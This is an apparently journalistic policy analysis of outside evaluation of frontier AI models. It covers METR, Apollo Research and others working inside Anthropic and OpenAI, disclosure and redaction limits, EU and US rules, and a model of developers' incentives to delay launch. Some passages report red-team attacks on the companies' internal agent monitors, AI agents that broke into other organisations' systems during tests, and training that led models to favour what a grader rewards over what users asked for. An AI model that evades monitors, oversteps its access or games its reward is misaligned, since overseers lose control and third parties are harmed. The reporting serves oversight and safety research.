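METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. In that time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so its conclusion may already have been out of date when people read it. Assessing models every few months avoids the rush before a launch, but the results can still lag behind the models.

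The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. However, each could have left the pilot without the public knowing, at any time before it approved its non-public information for the report. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions probably helped persuade four competitors to take part at once, but they also make the report a poor guide to which of the four is most careful.

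METR also tested the companies' procedures directly. It reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This work required more than ordinary access to a model, because it tested the companies' own monitoring.

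### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR grew out of METR's reviews of the company's risk reports. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

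Anthropic had a lot of control over these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions.

On 15 October Anthropic offered better terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-member METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

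Anthropic says it made this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

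### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo will look for this in training, evaluations and internal use, and publish two reports.

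METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't independent oversight.

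| Evaluator and company | Time and staff | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, first assessment | 12 August to 29 October; about 2.5 full-time staff | How much AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; six staff | Whether models undermine alignment or controls | OpenAI can request redactions and must formally confirm what employees say |
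| METR at OpenAI | – | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals during training | Work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

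NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage employees from reporting problems.

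OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Narrow assignments are a reasonable way to start, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public what limited their work, so readers should be able to see how narrow the first assignments were.

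### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far of what evaluators can learn inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI.

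METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 for the 1 September launch was much smaller. METR had ten business days of API access and ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

In the longer assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

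The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

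METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

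Access to unreleased models changed the result somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. The increase is small compared with the margin of error, so it is weaker evidence than the pattern of the scores.

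Access to private documents mattered more. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

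This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold meant to give early warning of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

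### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

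Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because if faster AI research is dangerous, a public account of how one company sped it up could add to the danger. But the same reason covers nearly everything an outsider would need to check METR's estimate. Even if Anthropic can redact only on narrow grounds, it may still remove most of the evidence on a subject like this one.

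Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) had made a general argument against relying on private evidence. She works at METR but was writing for herself. She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators of these risks mostly have to use judgment, whereas financial auditors can apply rules that other accountants know and accept. Other researchers can't correct the evaluators' judgment, or develop proper standards from it, without seeing the evidence.

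One compromise is to show the full evidence to someone who can keep it confidential. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance. Mowshowitz repeated a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to someone outside the company, but leaks might be harder to prevent.

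### What evaluators gain by staying

Evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to repeat all the setup each time a model is ready. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview, for example, lasted only 24 hours. That was too short for an outsider who still had to agree a contract and adapt their tests to contribute anything, but someone who already had an account, knew the monitoring system and had tested the previous checkpoint might have been able to contribute.

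Outside researchers also learn what to ask for. Von Arx told NPR that employees help them find their blind spots, and METR's interviews at Anthropic seem to have done this. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations at OpenAI unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

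The company still decides what evaluators can examine. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Giving evaluators more time inside the company doesn't solve either problem, and those with a valuable position there may have more to lose by criticising it.

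Few people can do this work, too. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI while still evaluating models before launch. Money doesn't seem to be its main constraint, since it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The companies recruit from the same small group of specialists. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A larger field of evaluators would make such conflicts easier to avoid, but training people takes time, and for now most of the experience is in a handful of organisations.

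Evaluators inside a company may also miss problems with the product. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers one training run, not the system prompt, filters and account checks that customers will encounter months later. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, so its public findings will cover only models already on sale.

### Assessing a model while it is in training

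Apollo Research argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* that outside assessment should begin during training. Its research with OpenAI suggests why waiting until the end may be too late. During reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be another model, decides which results to reward. Apollo and OpenAI found that as this training continues, models can increasingly favour what they expect the grader to reward over what the user asked for.

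Apollo Research points out that visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models. The models may be becoming better aligned, or they may just be getting better at doing whatever they believe earns a reward. Either change could produce the same good score on the final checkpoint. An assessor with checkpoints from the whole run could see whether reward-seeking had increased during training, then study the tasks and rewards to find out what had encouraged it.

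The pilot at OpenAI will try part of this. Apollo will receive selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened, to assess whether training rewarded models for undermining controls. METR will sample checkpoints from the large run it is studying and examine the model's recorded attempts at its training tasks. If the assessors find a problem early enough, the developer can change the rewards before its staff start using the model. But if they mostly receive records of finished runs, their findings will be more useful for the next model.

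Findings from the middle of a training run may not hold at the end, so assessors would have to follow the same model to the final checkpoint. The closer they work to training, the more of their evidence they will probably have to keep private, because training information is what developers are least willing to publish. Anthropic lists it as commercially sensitive, and the company's redactions in November covered much of what METR had learned about its research.

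## What do laws and codes require about timing?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily invited outside evaluators into their companies in 2026. Binding rules mostly concern model launches. The most detailed ones come from the European Union's AI Act and a code of practice that companies can use to comply with it.

The AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't require the company to involve anyone from outside.

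That requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but can choose another way to show that it does. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

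### Outside evaluation before a European launch

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, the first draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before deployment by the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and third parties. There was later talk of dropping outside evaluation altogether. The final version kept it as a requirement, but only for companies that sign, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final appendix on outside evaluation no longer names the AI Office as a tester.

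Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to carry out some of the model evaluations in that assessment, in addition to the company's own. Outsiders therefore have to test the model before its launch, unless an exception applies.

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. A release limited to American organisations, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1, would therefore not trigger the rule by itself.

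After launch, a company must repeat the full assessment when further training, new tools or more computation materially change what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse earlier results that still apply, so not every update will need a new outside test.

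### The two exceptions

A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the existing model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company applies this test to each risk separately. If a new model is better at cyberattacks but no better at biology, the company may need outside evaluators only for the cyber tests.

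This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model already on sale. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which a company usually launches because it is more capable. But the Code allows for a negligible margin of error and for minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. In principle, a company could use each new version as the reference for the next, and several small increases could add up before an outsider tested any of them.

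The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone, it can launch, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It also has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

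To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable security. Those who need to see commercial secrets must also agree to protect them. The company judges who meets these conditions. The appendix sets no standard for the terms the company must offer, so a company whose contract deterred every good evaluator might still try to claim the exception. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the company had made a serious effort to find evaluators.

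### What the 20 business days cover

The Code separately requires that evaluators get enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

The 20 business days are an example, so a company can argue that a familiar test needs less time. The period also covers the whole job, including design work that an evaluator could do before receiving the model, so the evaluator may have fewer than 20 days with the final checkpoint. Still, the figure is now published, and a company that gives an outsider three working days can be asked to explain the difference. Most access windows on record are shorter than 20 business days.

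A company that used both periods in full, one after the other, would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, before launch. Choosing an evaluator and agreeing a contract would add to that. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a company on that schedule would have to find its evaluators before it knew much about the model they would test.

The Code calls for deeper access than most evaluators have had. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's activations, gradients, token probabilities and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, and enough computing power to repeat failed runs. "Where appropriate" allows the company to refuse, since it has to weigh deeper access against the risk of theft.

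Signatories also promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its replies, without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps the tests out of the next model's training. But stored records can help investigate a test that goes wrong. Anthropic found the break-ins during Irregular's tests by reviewing stored test runs, so evaluators who run dangerous cyber tests have good reason to give permission for that purpose.

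### Who sees the results, and when

The Code doesn't let outside evaluators block a launch. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision. Its report must also describe the access the evaluators had, so the regulator should learn how long each one worked, even if the public doesn't.

The company must submit this report by the time it launches the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the company went ahead, but it doesn't have to contain the test results or the evaluators' own reports. Customers could therefore have a model for three weeks before the AI Office reads the outside evaluators' findings.

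### Access after release

Signatories must keep giving outsiders access after a model goes on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They should give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Each company chooses its evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, and it may let fewer evaluators use the less protected version.

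The usual researcher access programs don't offer this much. A signatory could comply by giving the deeper access to only a few specialist evaluators, so an academic with no connection to the company may benefit little.

The Code also has a provision close to the safe harbours that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or banning their accounts, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use a finding as a threat. The protection applies only to evaluators the company has admitted.

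They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of a finding. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. The Code sets no such limit for evaluators who test before release. Their reports go to the AI Office only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a contract like OpenAI's can still keep a finding from the public.

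### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to provide access. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts appointed by the Commission would be in a much stronger position than METR or UK AISI, because the company could not simply decline to be tested.

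Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

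Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it places a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power over the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

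The lawyers' reading fits the wording of the exemption well. The exemption leaves out testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and doesn't easily fit an agent that escapes by accident. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The reference to development would have very little effect if nothing before the launch counted. Signatories to the Code have also agreed to manage risks over a model's whole life and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved.

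The two provisions can be read together. The exemption could protect the experiment, while the Commission could still ask, once the model is on sale, whether the company had properly assessed the dangers the experiment revealed. The Commission could then examine the history of a released model but not supervise research as it happens, and it would have no authority over a model the company never sold in Europe.

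A win for the Commission would not by itself give outsiders earlier access. During development, signatories have to run only "lighter-touch" evaluations, at points such as when a model reaches a set amount of training or becomes available to more users, and these evaluations don't have to follow the appendix that requires external evaluators. Under the Code, companies must also stop using a model if they find its risks unacceptable. That rule covers internal deployment, but a company can make the judgment without outside evaluators.

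### California, New York and audit bills

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at the same time as they deploy it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can deploy a model without third-party evaluation as long as they disclose this.

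The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess risks. Developers can face a penalty for not following their framework. A promise in it that outsiders will test every major model before launch is therefore enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can give testers early access without publishing anything. But giving a model to partner companies for their own use appears to count. If so, Anthropic owed the public a report when it gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners, well before any general release.

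SB 53 also covers models used only inside the company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state gets some information about internal models that the EU's Code would not require until launch, but this information is the company's own account, and no outsider has to check it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

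After amendments agreed with the governor, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on disclosure and does not require external testing before release. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

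Some state legislators have also proposed audits, as in Illinois' HB 4705. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A yearly audit of whether a company follows its own procedures could catch things that a test of one model misses, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone outside the company had tested a particular model before launch.

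### From Seoul to the White House accord

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included internal and external security testing before release. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments set no minimum length for the tests and did not specify who the outside testers should be.

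At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to consider, where appropriate, the results of evaluations by outsiders such as independent third parties, the companies' home governments and other bodies those governments approved. Under that wording, an American company had no particular duty to let the British institute test its models, even though Britain co-hosted the summit.

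Industry guidance has kept the same qualification. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". It describes these assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims or supplement the company's expertise, so the company decides when it needs either.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations, but it is voluntary and can't oblige developers to give evaluators access. It gives evaluators a common position when they negotiate and helps readers tell whether an evaluation met a known minimum.

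On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Almost four months earlier, Executive Order 14409 had created a voluntary route for government testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

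The auditor assesses whether the controls work. Since these cover training, an audit could in theory start long before launch, and earlier than the EU's Code would require. But the companies did not promise to wait for an audit before releasing a model. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

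The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They would also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. The auditors' work has no deadline. Each auditor will start at least a month before the standards are due, so an early audit may have little to measure the company against.

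| Instrument | Trigger | Timing | Who gets access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk on the EU market | Company evaluates the model; no fixed period for outsiders | The Commission and experts it appoints, if it orders an evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
| EU Code, before release | A signatory's launch in the EU, or a material change to the model | Before launch; at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most tests | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | None of its own; the Act still applies |
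| EU Code, after release | The model is on the EU market | While the company monitors the model; publication delayed by no more than 30 business days in most cases | An adequate number of independent evaluators, free of charge | None of its own; the Act still applies |
| California SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model; internal use | Public report by deployment; summaries on internal use normally every three months | Nobody; large developers disclose third parties' involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
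| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| AEF-1 | A third-party evaluation that adopts the standard | Agreed between developer and evaluator | The evaluator | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A signatory's frontier model | Risk assessment before deployment, and earlier "as appropriate" | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" | None |
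| White House accord, 2026 | A signatory trains and deploys frontier models | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | An external auditor or evaluator | None |

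## What does each order reward developers and evaluators for doing?

Few of these laws and codes set a length for outside tests, so the developer usually decides how long to wait before launch. Waiting costs it sales, while other people would bear much of the harm from an undiscovered flaw.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a new model has probability p of containing a serious flaw, and finding the flaw before launch would avoid harm worth H. If the flaw exists, evaluators who test for d days find it with probability q(d) = 1 − exp(−d/10). Their chance of finding it is 39 percent after 5 days, 63 percent after 10 and 86 percent after 20, with each extra day adding less than the one before.

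Every day of delay costs the developer c. The developer also bears a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. A wait of d days is then worth s·p·H·q(d) − c·d to the developer, which gains from waiting longer as long as

s·p·H·q′(d) > c.

Here q′(d) = exp(−d/10)/10 is the rate at which the chance of finding the flaw is rising after d days. The best wait for the developer is 10 × ln(s·p·H/10c) days, or zero if that is negative.

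In an invented example where p is 2 percent, H is $20 billion and c is $5 million, the expected harm is $400 million. The last column of the table shows all the harm avoided, whoever would have suffered it, minus the cost of the delay.

| Developer's share of the harm (s) | Developer's best wait | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 21 days | 88% | $246 million |
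| 25% | About 7 days | 50% | $165 million |
| 10% | None | 0% | $0 |

In this example, a developer stops waiting altogether once its share falls below 12.5 percent, or $2.5 billion. Fines alone may not raise its share to that level, since the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that outside tests don't have to delay the launch, because evaluators can work while the developer finishes its safeguards and prepares for release. If they get access 20 days before the developer would have been ready anyway, they have an 86 percent chance of finding the flaw with almost no lost sales, and even a developer with a 10 percent share has little reason to object. The developer still has to spend staff time on the evaluators, and they test an earlier version. But starting outside tests sooner is a much smaller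 demand on a developer than launching later.

Set-up time can determine whether a developer allows testing. Suppose the first five days of a delay go to signing contracts and fixing broken test environments. The developer with a 25 percent share would need to wait about 12 days for a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw. The delay would cost it $60 million and save it an expected $50 million, so it would skip the tests. The same developer might give a week to evaluators who already have a contract and working tools.

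The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once somebody finds it. If the developer can fix only half of what evaluators find, the value of testing halves, and the developer with a 25 percent share again has no reason to wait. If a company's own policy requires expensive safeguards once an AI model passes some threshold, the company also has a motive to avoid tests that might show the threshold has been passed. But a good report from a respected evaluator may help sell the AI model, which rewards the developer for inviting evaluators, though not necessarily the ones most likely to find problems.

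### When a rival is about to launch

A rival's launch raises the cost of each day's delay, because customers can go elsewhere. If this cost, c, doubles to $10 million, the developer that bears all the harm cuts its wait from 21 days to 14, and the one that bears a quarter of it stops waiting. The rival's launch can also reduce the harm that waiting avoids, because holding back a model protects fewer people if criminals can already buy an equally dangerous one.

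OpenAI wrote this second effect into its safety policy. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

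Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The conditions are stricter than a promise to match whatever competitors do, and a public announcement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject an internal group's safety recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. If every developer adopted the same provision, one careless release could lower the requirements at all of them, even if each stayed slightly stricter than the company it was responding to.

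The provision may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. It now requires a monitoring system that adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

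So a developer will sometimes give up a lot for safety while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the framework's critical level for cyber abilities. Neither was a report from an outside evaluator. The break-in had already embarrassed OpenAI and damaged another company, and events like that increase the share of the harm that falls on the developer.

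OpenAI has since argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. In December it proposed that developers adopt shared limits and show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under a shared rule, a company would lose less business by waiting, because its customers could not switch to a rival that had skipped the tests. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it, so it does not yet give any developer a reason to wait.

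Competition can also encourage testing. Brundage and colleagues note that it, along with reputational and legal pressure, leads most leading developers to do some safety testing. When their paper came out in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. A company that sells to banks and governments probably gains more from a good safety record than one mainly trying to catch up.

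### Before release: who can afford to criticise?

| Order of access | Who pays | Who may publish | Whom the developer can drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before customers | Foundations, governments and developers | Evaluators, usually after the developer's review or with its approval | Any evaluator, by not inviting it to test the next model |
| Alongside customers | Researchers and their funders, sometimes with the developer's credits | Anyone with access | Individual account holders, but not researchers in general |
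| After customers | The same people, once they can get access | Anyone with access | Anyone, until general availability |

The more familiar problem is that an evaluator that depends on developers' contracts for income has a reason to keep those clients happy. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the way some financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. But an evaluator that refuses all payment still needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lead developers to withdraw their access. Press coverage adds to this pressure, because a developer that gets bad headlines from a report may hesitate to invite the evaluator back.

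It is hard to tell how often evaluators give in, because outsiders don't see what an evaluator deleted. There is some evidence that evaluators can resist developers without losing access. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic later gave it much deeper access. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI still invited Apollo to work inside the company. But these are two of the best-known evaluators in a small field, and dropping METR would attract attention that dropping a new group of three people would not.

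The contract also affects what evaluators choose to study. If a developer can withhold approval to publish, an evaluator gets more public credit for a safe, standard measurement than for an unusual experiment that may never be published. Even with good publication rights, an evaluator may have to leave out the evidence behind its conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic.

The launch date also gives an evaluator a professional reason to describe tentative findings mildly, even if nobody at the developer asks it to. Suppose it sees something alarming two days before launch but needs another week to confirm it. If it raises the alarm and turns out to be wrong, the developer loses a week of sales and knows to blame the evaluator. If it says little and the problem is real, the consequences may take months to appear, and several other testers will have missed the problem too.

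### Evidence from drug deadlines

Drug regulation is a well-studied case of experts reviewing products against a deadline. For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for faster decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, and company fees paid about half the cost of the reviews.

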